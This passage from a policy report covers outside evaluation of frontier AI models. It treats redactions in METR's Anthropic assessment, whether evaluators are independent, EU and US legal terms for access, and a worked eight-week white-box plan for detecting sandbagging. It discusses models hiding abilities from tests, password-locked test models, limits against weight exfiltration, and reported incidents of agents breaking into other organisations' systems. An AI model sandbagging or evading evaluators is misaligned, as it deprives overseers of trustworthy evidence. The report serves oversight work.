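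Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, but it had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. Because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, Anthropic could remove almost everything that would let others test those conclusions.

The redactions matter even more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. A reader could reasonably trust METR to get a simple calculation right, but other experts might interpret this evidence differently if they could see it.

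Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern about training methods, and publishing the details could worsen the acceleration METR was investigating. But it doesn't justify withholding those details from everyone outside the company.

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

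Anthropic could let a few cleared specialists from AISI, with which it already works, read the evidence in a supervised room and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions. This would avoid both publishing everything and sending the committee a copy that might leak. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a board committee already receives the unredacted findings, though that committee is part of OpenAI.

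Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter proposal that the U.S. Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would at least let Congress obtain the evidence without Anthropic's permission, which METR can't do.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name, before the release of METR's assessment, which turned out to be a good example of the problem she describes.

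### Is METR independent enough?

AP (2026) reported the finding and described METR as an independent monitoring group. Gyges had argued in September that METR isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic and can't act as a check on it.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

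Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens that would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits there is no proof that the money was meant for METR from the start.

METR's size is another concern. Gyges puts it at about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.

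The most basic objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Everyone at METR knows that Anthropic can ask them to leave if they become a nuisance.

METR has answers to some of these points. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably hire more people and survive losing one company's cooperation. Free tokens and inside access would be harder to replace, and METR acknowledges that it makes significant use of the tokens. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence, and free tokens fit poorly with that. METR could fix this by paying for what it uses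 or by disclosing what it would have cost.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that a friendly reviewer might have mentioned only in private.

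The November assessment is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks. The finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast isn't especially embarrassing for a company that sells those models, and it supports Amodei's public argument that the industry should slow down. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR wants to publish something that could lose Anthropic a major customer or delay a release. Until then, METR's record suggests it is honest and competent, but doesn't resolve Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access.

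### Compared with resident bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with bank supervision holds up in some respects and fails in others:

| | Resident bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | The law | An agreement with the company |
| Choice of staff | The agency decides | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Number of people | About 65 from the OCC at JPMorgan in 2012 | Six from METR at Anthropic, six from Apollo Research at OpenAI |
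| Access to records | Almost anything they ask for | Close to that of the risk team at Anthropic, an agreed scope at OpenAI |
| Questions to staff | Under oath if necessary | No power to compel an answer |
| Payment | Banks pay compulsory fees to the OCC | METR takes no fee from Anthropic, nor Transluce from OpenAI, but both companies supply computing |
| After a bad finding | Deadlines, orders and fines | Publication, and sometimes a report to the board |
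| Publication | The bank and the examiners must keep most findings secret | The evaluator publishes, after redactions |

Staff numbers may be the easiest difference to fix, since METR has the money to grow. Specialists could also come in for a particular test, as they do at banks. For instance, if only two of METR's six people at Anthropic can do white-box work, Anthropic could admit a third specialist for the few weeks a fine-tuning study takes.

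The lack of enforcement is harder to fix. An AI company that ignores a serious finding faces bad publicity if the finding isn't redacted. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. This would help, because a company that has publicly claimed "our monitoring covers all internal use" will find it harder to dismiss a report that some internal use is unmonitored.

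Like bank examiners, embedded evaluators also face pressure to get along with the company, and probably more of it. The New York Fed staff Beim interviewed deferred to banks even though the banks had no power to remove them. An evaluator who hopes for a fuller assessment next year, as Transluce does at OpenAI, has another reason to be agreeable. OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and a cooling-off period, which address jobs and money but not friendships or the hope of more access.

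The AI arrangements are clearly better only on publication. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to the threshold than its public report suggested, whereas a bank examiner would usually have had to keep such a finding secret.

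## Legal terms for access, payment and disclosure

METR and the other embedded evaluators work at AI companies because the companies invited them. The European Union has a law that can force a company to let evaluators in. In the United States, access still depends mostly on contracts. Either way, someone has to settle the same points before the work starts:

| Question | Typical voluntary arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
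|---|---|---|
| Who can compel access? | Nobody, and the company can let the contract run out | A regulator, or an evaluator with a fixed term the company can't cut short |
| What follows a refusal? | A sentence in the evaluator's report | A fine or a ban on release |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The company | A regulator or an independent board |
| Who pays? | The company or a charity | All companies, through a levy |
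| What enforces secrecy? | A confidentiality agreement | A legal duty as well, with criminal penalties |
| Who sees the full report? | The company and perhaps its board | A regulator too |
| What does the public see? | Whatever the company leaves in | A version in which the company has had to justify each removal |

### Article 92 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The provision reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate these models to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if the company's documents are not enough to establish this. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists.

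The AI Office normally starts by requesting documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. The office may then discuss internal tests with the company. If that isn't enough, the Commission sends a formal request for access, which must state its purpose, a deadline and the fine for refusing.

Article 92 mentions access through interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. The rules of procedure, in force since August 10, 2026, are much more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the weights and the machines that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" as the model runs, which seems to cover probes and steering. The Commission can also ask for everything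 the company's employees can use, and set a minimum connection speed. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, so the Commission should name it in the request.

"Access to model weights" could mean receiving a copy of the weights or using them on the company's servers. The Act's confidentiality article supports the second reading, because it limits authorities to information they strictly need. If the Commission could run all its tests on the company's servers, it would struggle to show that it needs a copy.

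The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This protects the test questions, but the company may rely on the same logs to notice someone stealing the weights. A hardware limit on outgoing data would help, since it can count bytes without recording their contents.

### Experts, fines and the first requests

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert, but the Commission decides, so the company has less control over the experts than OpenAI has over Transluce's staff. The question about past contracts could count against METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which have recent agreements with AI companies and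 are among the few organisations that know how to examine these models closely.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act applies the higher of the two limits, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also act against a model that looks dangerous. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman as saying in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

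By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the office asked both companies about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, because the documents they had volunteered weren't sufficient. If their answers aren't sufficient either, the office would have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

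The companies might dispute whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether it covers models that escape during testing. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the power to keep a model off the market supports this view. The Act is harder to apply to a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. Embedded evaluators can study such a model if the company agrees, so voluntary access may cover models that the law does not.

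### What counts as "appropriate" access

The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators assess their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. They must also give evaluators appropriate access, information and time.

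Charnock and colleagues suggest choosing among their three access levels according to the release. Queries alone (AL1) might be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access, such as to log-probabilities (AL2), would suit a significant increase in abilities. They would reserve white-box access (AL3) for the largest increases, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

A company could argue for giving less access, but one of the code's standards for appropriate access is "the state of the art", which changes as companies provide more. If Goodfire can safely study the internals of OpenAI's models, other companies will find it harder to argue that they can only let outsiders send prompts.

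The AI Office may soon say more, as it plans to hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have, for how long, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their findings.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also written terms of their own. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems. Its central requirement on access, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Each part of that clause matters when someone turns it into a contract:

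- **"Sufficient"** ties the access to the question. It doesn't matter how much access the company gave its last evaluator.
- **"Technical access"** suggests the use of the system itself, so a folder of documents wouldn't be enough.
- **"Specific system characteristics"** means the two sides have to name what they are testing before they can say what access it needs. "System" can include safety filters as well as the model.

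If a company claims that its filters block dangerous biology questions, an evaluator can test this with prompts. Prompts aren't enough to test a claim that the model lacks the knowledge, because in Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning recovered knowledge that prompts couldn't. The same clause therefore requires white-box access for some claims and not for others.

AEF-1 describes its terms as "minimum operating conditions", so an evaluation can satisfy them and still be shallow. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. A company could exploit this by making only narrow claims, or by insisting that prompt access is sufficient. The contract should let the evaluator decide what access is sufficient and, if the company refuses to provide it, report that the claim remains untested.

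### American laws and bills

No American law gives an outside evaluator a general right to examine an AI model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. California may go further. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on December 8 that state lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies.

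*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A company could meet this deadline and still allow only black-box tests unless the government also sets terms for the auditor's access.

Members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals, and Anthropic has circulated a fourth. None is law:

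| Proposal | Who would evaluate | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the company | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before each advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
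| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model only for specified imminent dangers |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, which would avoid Europe's uncertainty about internal models. As federal staff, the evaluators would also fall under the Trade Secrets Act. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

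The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would need fewer government specialists, but they depend on finding private evaluators who can resist pressure from the companies.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that these terms might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic has since said it will revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*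 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so someone who found one in the first week of a three-month assessment could wait almost three months to report it. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator finds the danger.

### Trade agreements and source code

A company might cite a trade agreement to object to a government's demand for its code. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), a member country can't require access to the source code of another member's software, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software.

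The USMCA makes an exception that lets regulators and courts order a company to provide code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or legal case, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore examine an American company's safety filters after an incident. It would find it harder to defend a rule requiring every company to deposit its code before selling anything, as slot-machine makers do. However, the agreement also has general exceptions, including one for national security.

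Other trade agreements set different limits on demands for source code. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, restricts these demands only for mass-market software and excludes software used in critical infrastructure. The agreement between the EU and Britain makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting people's safety online. In 2023, the United States stopped supporting a similar ban in World Trade Organization talks, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

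Weights probably don't count as source code, because training produces them and no programmer writes them. No court appears to have settled the point. The software that runs the model and filters its answers does have source code, so the restrictions could still affect an evaluator who needs to check whether the company sends test accounts to a safer model.

### Who pays the evaluator

In many industries, the company under examination chooses and pays its auditor. Some of the best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, working with the state regulator, changed the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat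 some of the measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. An arrangement for AI could sensibly copy all the changes.

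Anthropic's draft lets companies pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator might still soften its findings to get the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies.

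With a levy, AI companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly. If companies with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid $1 for every $10,000 of revenue, the levy would raise $10 million a year. An independent board could then choose evaluators and give each a fixed term.

The main difficulty is the shortage of qualified evaluators. Random assignment achieves little if only three organisations can do the work, and each would soon have examined the systems of several rival companies. The board could reduce that exposure by assigning different people to different companies.

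### Could criminal penalties replace technical limits?

Officials at the FDA and the bank regulators can be imprisoned for disclosing trade secrets. If that threat is enough to protect drug formulas, an AI company could perhaps give its weights to any evaluator who accepted the same penalty, without using restricted interfaces or limits on outgoing data.

This may work for officials because their agency can vet them before they see anything, and an official who leaks loses their career and risks prison. The agency also has its own security staff and a strong interest in being trusted next time. But these safeguards did not stop intruders from reading the OCC's email for more than a year.

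The EU relies less on the threat of prison. Its founding treaties require officials to keep companies' secrets even after leaving office, but don't set a criminal penalty. The Commission's outside experts have the same duty of secrecy. The Commission must assess experts' security before appointing them and can dismiss any who fail to maintain it.

Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, private evaluators in the United States can already be imprisoned for up to ten years for stealing a trade secret, or 15 years if they do it to benefit a foreign government. The Trade Secrets Act, which covers officials, allows up to one year. Extending that penalty to private evaluators would therefore add little deterrence against deliberate theft, though it could cover disclosures that don't amount to theft.

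Even the longer prison sentences don't reliably prevent copying. According to American prosecutors, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered this in December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026, but by then the files had been outside Google's control for years.

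A rough calculation shows why weights are especially hard to protect this way. Someone who thinks only about money will be deterred if:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the theft

If a buyer offers an evaluator $10 million for a model's weights and the chance of punishment is 10%, the punishment has to feel worse than losing $100 million to deter the theft. Ten years in prison may well feel that bad to most evaluators. But a government that wants the weights could also offer the thief a safe place to live, which brings the chance of punishment close to zero. The threat of punishment also does not prevent honest mistakes.

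A confidentiality agreement offers even weaker protection, because a leaked model could cost its owner billions of dollars and a nonprofit could not pay damages that large.

Legal penalties are more useful for training methods and other know-how. For the weights, they should supplement technical limits, not replace them.

Evaluators bound by a broad duty of secrecy may also be afraid to report a danger. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. But there may be no violation to report when a model helps someone make a weapon. The contract should therefore name a regulator whom evaluators may always tell about a serious danger, and the company should promise not to sue them for doing so.

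### Who reads the report

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. This would have helped with METR's assessment of Anthropic, where even a parliamentary committee couldn't get the evidence behind the conclusions.

The Commission's procedure for fines handles redactions well. If a company says a document contains business secrets, the Commission can require the company to justify the claim for each document or passage, supply a readable version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each removal. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose something the company considers secret, it must give the company at least a week to object.

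Applied to METR's report, this might have replaced the missing passages with notes such as "growth in computing power at three stages of training". Readers would at least have known what kind of evidence METR had. However, the procedure doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation, so European law could force a company to open its model without the public learning the result.

Some details should stay secret no matter who holds the report. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article summarised by UK AISI, recommends publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive test data on weapons and hacking, along with ways around a model's safeguards. Some details may only need to be withheld for a time. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing. A contract could set a similar limit for a weakness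 in a safety filter, but instructions for making a weapon would stay dangerous even after the company fixed the filter.

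## A worked plan for one white-box evaluation

Contract terms are easier to judge in a particular case, so this section uses an invented one. A company has trained a model with a trillion one-byte parameters and reports that the model is weak at hacking, dangerous biology and AI research. Six outside evaluators have eight weeks, or 40 working days, to find out whether the model hides its abilities in tests.

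At eight hours a day, the team has 6 × 40 × 8 = 1,920 person-hours. The blue team in the sandbagging contest had 240 person-hours for five models, but Taylor and colleagues started counting only when the blue team received the models, so it could prepare its methods beforehand. The evaluation team should also take about a month before day one to prepare, mostly by writing fine-tuning examples and getting its programs approved.

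### From a question to a claim

The company first has to make a claim that a test could refute, as Apollo Research recommends. In this plan, it signs the statement "Our reported scores for hacking, biology and AI research are within 10 percentage points of the best the model can do."

Before they see any results, the evaluators write down how they will judge this statement. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a record because evaluators can otherwise adjust their criteria to fit what they find. Suppose the model gets 40% on the biology test with ordinary prompts and 58% after fine-tuning, while an older model that the team trusts goes from 40% to 47%:

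gain = 58 − 40 = 18 points
gain beyond the older model's = 18 − 7 = 11 points

The 18-point gain refutes the company's statement, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since honest models also gain from fine-tuning. The team decides in advance to investigate, rather than make an accusation, if the extra gain is 10 points or more.

Small tests can produce such a gap by chance. With 1,000 questions, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. With only 100 hacking challenges, the margin would be about 19 points, so the team should run each challenge ten times. This reduces the margin to 6 points or less for that set of challenges.

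### Choosing the tests and where to run them

The team starts with prompts because prompting takes few resources. In a trial round before the main contest, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box methods mostly worked on simple sandbagging models. The team also gives the same prompts to earlier checkpoints. If the hacking score rises for most of training and then drops while general programming skill keeps improving, the team has a reason to investigate further.

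Fine-tuning is the main test. The contest allowed at most 16 demonstrations per task, to imitate what people could write by hand. This team fine-tunes both models on 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations of each of the three abilities, for a total of 18 runs. It then uses probes and steering, mainly to check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The plan leaves out gradient-guided attacks, which are better for testing safeguards than for finding hidden abilities. The team also won't train a new sparse autoencoder, but will use one if the company already has it.

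| Weeks | Work | Where it runs | What the team takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash the weights and test the limit on outgoing data | On site | Hashes and a short log |
| 1–2 | Try the methods on a model known to sandbag | Interface | Scores |
| 2–3 | Prompt the model and its checkpoints | Anywhere, since this needs only outputs | Transcripts |
| 3–5 | Fine-tune | Interface | Answers and scores |
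| 4–6 | Probe and steer | Interface | Rounded scores and the model's text |
| 6–7 | Investigate odd results in the raw activations | On site | Written notes |
| 8 | Finish the report | On site | The draft |

The plan includes the exercise in weeks one and two because both sandbagging models in the contest came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, and the methods might not work on one 14 times larger. Two evaluators use the fine-tuning service to make a password-locked copy. Under the contest's rule, the password must raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 points. They then give the other four evaluators this copy and a harmless one. If the four can't tell which is which, a clean result on the real model will be weak evidence that it isn't sandbagging. Success would be only modestly reassuring, because a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to unlock.

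### The limit on outgoing data

The company caps the team's outgoing data at 200 MB a day:

200 MB × 40 days = 8 GB, or 0.8% of the 1 TB of weights

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that the amount of data leaving a data centre limits how much anyone can steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing a cap on that amount in hardware.

The contract has to state the total as well as the daily figure. If the link stays open at weekends, it would let out 11.2 GB over the 56 days of an eight-week period. That is uncomfortably close to 12.5 GB, the smallest and most speculative size for a compressed copy in the earlier estimate.

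Even 8 GB is enough to do harm. The model's last layer would be about 1.6 GB, so someone could smuggle it out in eight days. A training recipe or a prompt that defeats the safeguards is small enough to send out in the first second. The plan therefore bans the export of raw activations, which a thief could use to work out weights, and requires a person to review every file.

In the review, a program first rejects everything except plain text and tables of rounded numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends fixed formats of this kind, and a rule that every message leaving the server must respond to an incoming request. A member of the company's security staff then checks each file against the evaluators' description of it. 200 MB of text is about 30 million words, more than anyone can read in a day, so the reviewer reads samples and anything that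 looks odd. Someone could still hide data in the choice of words or the last digit of a score, but the cap limits how much.

The reviewer will see some of the test questions, so the company promises not to keep them or train on them. The evaluators also add distinctive made-up phrases to the questions. If a later model can complete those phrases, the company has probably broken its promise.

Text compresses much better than weights do. If the company's server shrinks transcripts to a quarter of their size after the review, the same work fits under 50 MB a day, or 2 GB in total. The company could start with a 200 MB cap and lower it once it knows how much data the team uses.

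### Who checks the hash

On the first morning, two evaluators hash the weights with a tool they brought, and both sides sign the result. If the company plans to serve a compressed version to the public, the evaluators hash that too and repeat the main tests on it.

The contract names one of these two evaluators, and a substitute, to compare the signed hashes with the deployed model. The company's engineers can help but can't do the check on their own. Release comes after day 40, when the team will have moved on to other work, so the budget has to include a few days for the check.

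### Publication and refusal

The two sides agree on these terms before the work starts:

- The company sees the draft ten working days before publication and can correct factual errors. The report prints any objection that the evaluators reject.
- The company can remove details of its training methods, details that would help someone steal the weights, and details that would help someone misuse the model. It has to give a reason for each removal.
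- The report describes what the company removed and identifies the conclusions that depend on it.
- The company's board and a named government institute receive the full version.
- An arbitrator settles disputes within five working days.

METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. It would help to agree at the start on a few neutral phrases for describing redactions, such as "results from an unreleased model".

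The plan includes an arbitrator because evaluators may not want to argue with the company. METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies it assessed in spring 2026 affected its work. It offered them a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. In this plan, either side can leave early, but the evaluators can say publicly that it happened and why.

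If the company refuses a request for access, it has two working days to explain why in writing, and a named executive then has three more to resolve the dispute. If access still hasn't been granted, the evaluators treat the refusal as final and report that the company's statement about that ability is unsupported. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification, and point to similar practice in financial auditing. The inference should be modest, so a refusal to allow fine-tuning on biology is a reason not to believe the biology score, but it isn't evidence that the model is sandbagging.

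Companies can also narrow an evaluation instead of refusing it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the two organizations' four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. This plan therefore attaches the list of 18 fine-tuning runs to the contract, so everyone can see if the company later allows only ten.

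### How the plan could go wrong

| Problem | Early sign |
|---|---|
| The company releases a different model | The hash doesn't match, or the public model answers fixed prompts differently |
| Approvals are slow | A routine request waits more than a day in week one |
| The company redacts the key evidence | It objects to most of the evidence in the week-four outline |
| Someone compromises an evaluator's laptop | The company's log contains a run that nobody on the team recognises |
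| The company updates the model in week five | The daily hash changes |

**A substituted model.** Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. Suppose the tested model starts its answer to a certain prompt with "Yes" 40% of the time. If the public service runs the same model, 500 queries should produce about 200 such answers, and 19 times out of 20 the count will fall between 179 and 221. A count of 150 would mean something has changed, though it might be the standing instructions and not the weights. Anyone with an ordinary account can run this check, so the company may not notice it.

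If each of the 18 fine-tuning runs needs its own approval and waits a day for it, the team loses almost half its time. The company should therefore approve the general procedure once, before day one. The contract extends the evaluation by a day for each day of delay the company causes, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

**Redaction.** In week four, the team sends the company a two-page outline of the evidence it expects to cite, so that it can find out what it may publish before week eight. If the company wants to remove most of the evidence, the team still has time to collect some that is easier to publish, such as scores before and after fine-tuning on a public set of questions.

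In February 2026, METR described controls on its computers, including a list of permitted programs and automatic escalation of any alert that stays open for 12 hours. But in March, attackers stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud server, which was outside those controls, and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) valued the stolen computing at about $600,000. Its staff missed the theft partly because they were used to heavy traffic and strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit to alert them.

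The team's keys work only on laptops that the company has approved, and each key has a daily spending limit. Every evening, one evaluator compares the company's log with the team's own list of runs. If something doesn't match, the team can follow METR's response by cutting off the researcher's access, saving a copy of the affected machine for investigation, replacing every key, wiping the laptop and telling the company. A thief who went unnoticed for three weeks and used the whole allowance would get 3 GB (15 × 200 MB). That could include dangerous answers from a fine-tuned model, which is a good reason to delete transcripts once the team has finished with them.

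**If the company updates the model in week five**, it has to keep the original version running until day 40. The team finishes its work on that version, then spends three days in week seven repeating the prompts and the one-example fine-tuning on the new one. The report gives the hash of each version. If the company has changed only its safety filters, the team doesn't need to repeat anything, because it tested the model's abilities with the filters off. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically after a material change, but note that nobody has agreed on what counts as one. This contract counts any change to the weights as material.

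### What the evaluation could claim

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an audit. They give the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty:

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
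| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring, and compromised hardware supplies |
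| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to follow by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The invented evaluation doesn't exactly match any of these levels. Its white-box tests resemble AAL-3, but they cover one model for eight weeks, and the team hardly looks at how the company makes decisions. The safest rating is AAL-1 for the company as a whole, with stronger evidence than usual about one model. The cost also fits AAL-1. If each evaluator costs $300,000 a year, six people for 12 weeks, including the month of preparation, cost about $415,000, excluding computing.

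If the tests found nothing, the report could reasonably state:

"We fine-tuned the model with the attached hash on up to 16 examples each of hacking, biology and AI research tasks. Its scores rose by no more than 4 points beyond those of an older model. We found no evidence that it hides these abilities."

The evaluators couldn't claim that the model hides nothing else, or that it would reveal an ability that resists fine-tuning. They also couldn't say much about the company's other models. An audit can be right about the flagship model and miss a riskier one that the company uses internally, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness."

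To reach AAL-2, the team would need to stay longer, interview staff in several departments, check samples of the training logs and keep monitoring the model after release. By the estimates above, that could more than double the cost. The extra cost would probably be worth paying if the company's staff already use a stronger model than the one it plans to release.
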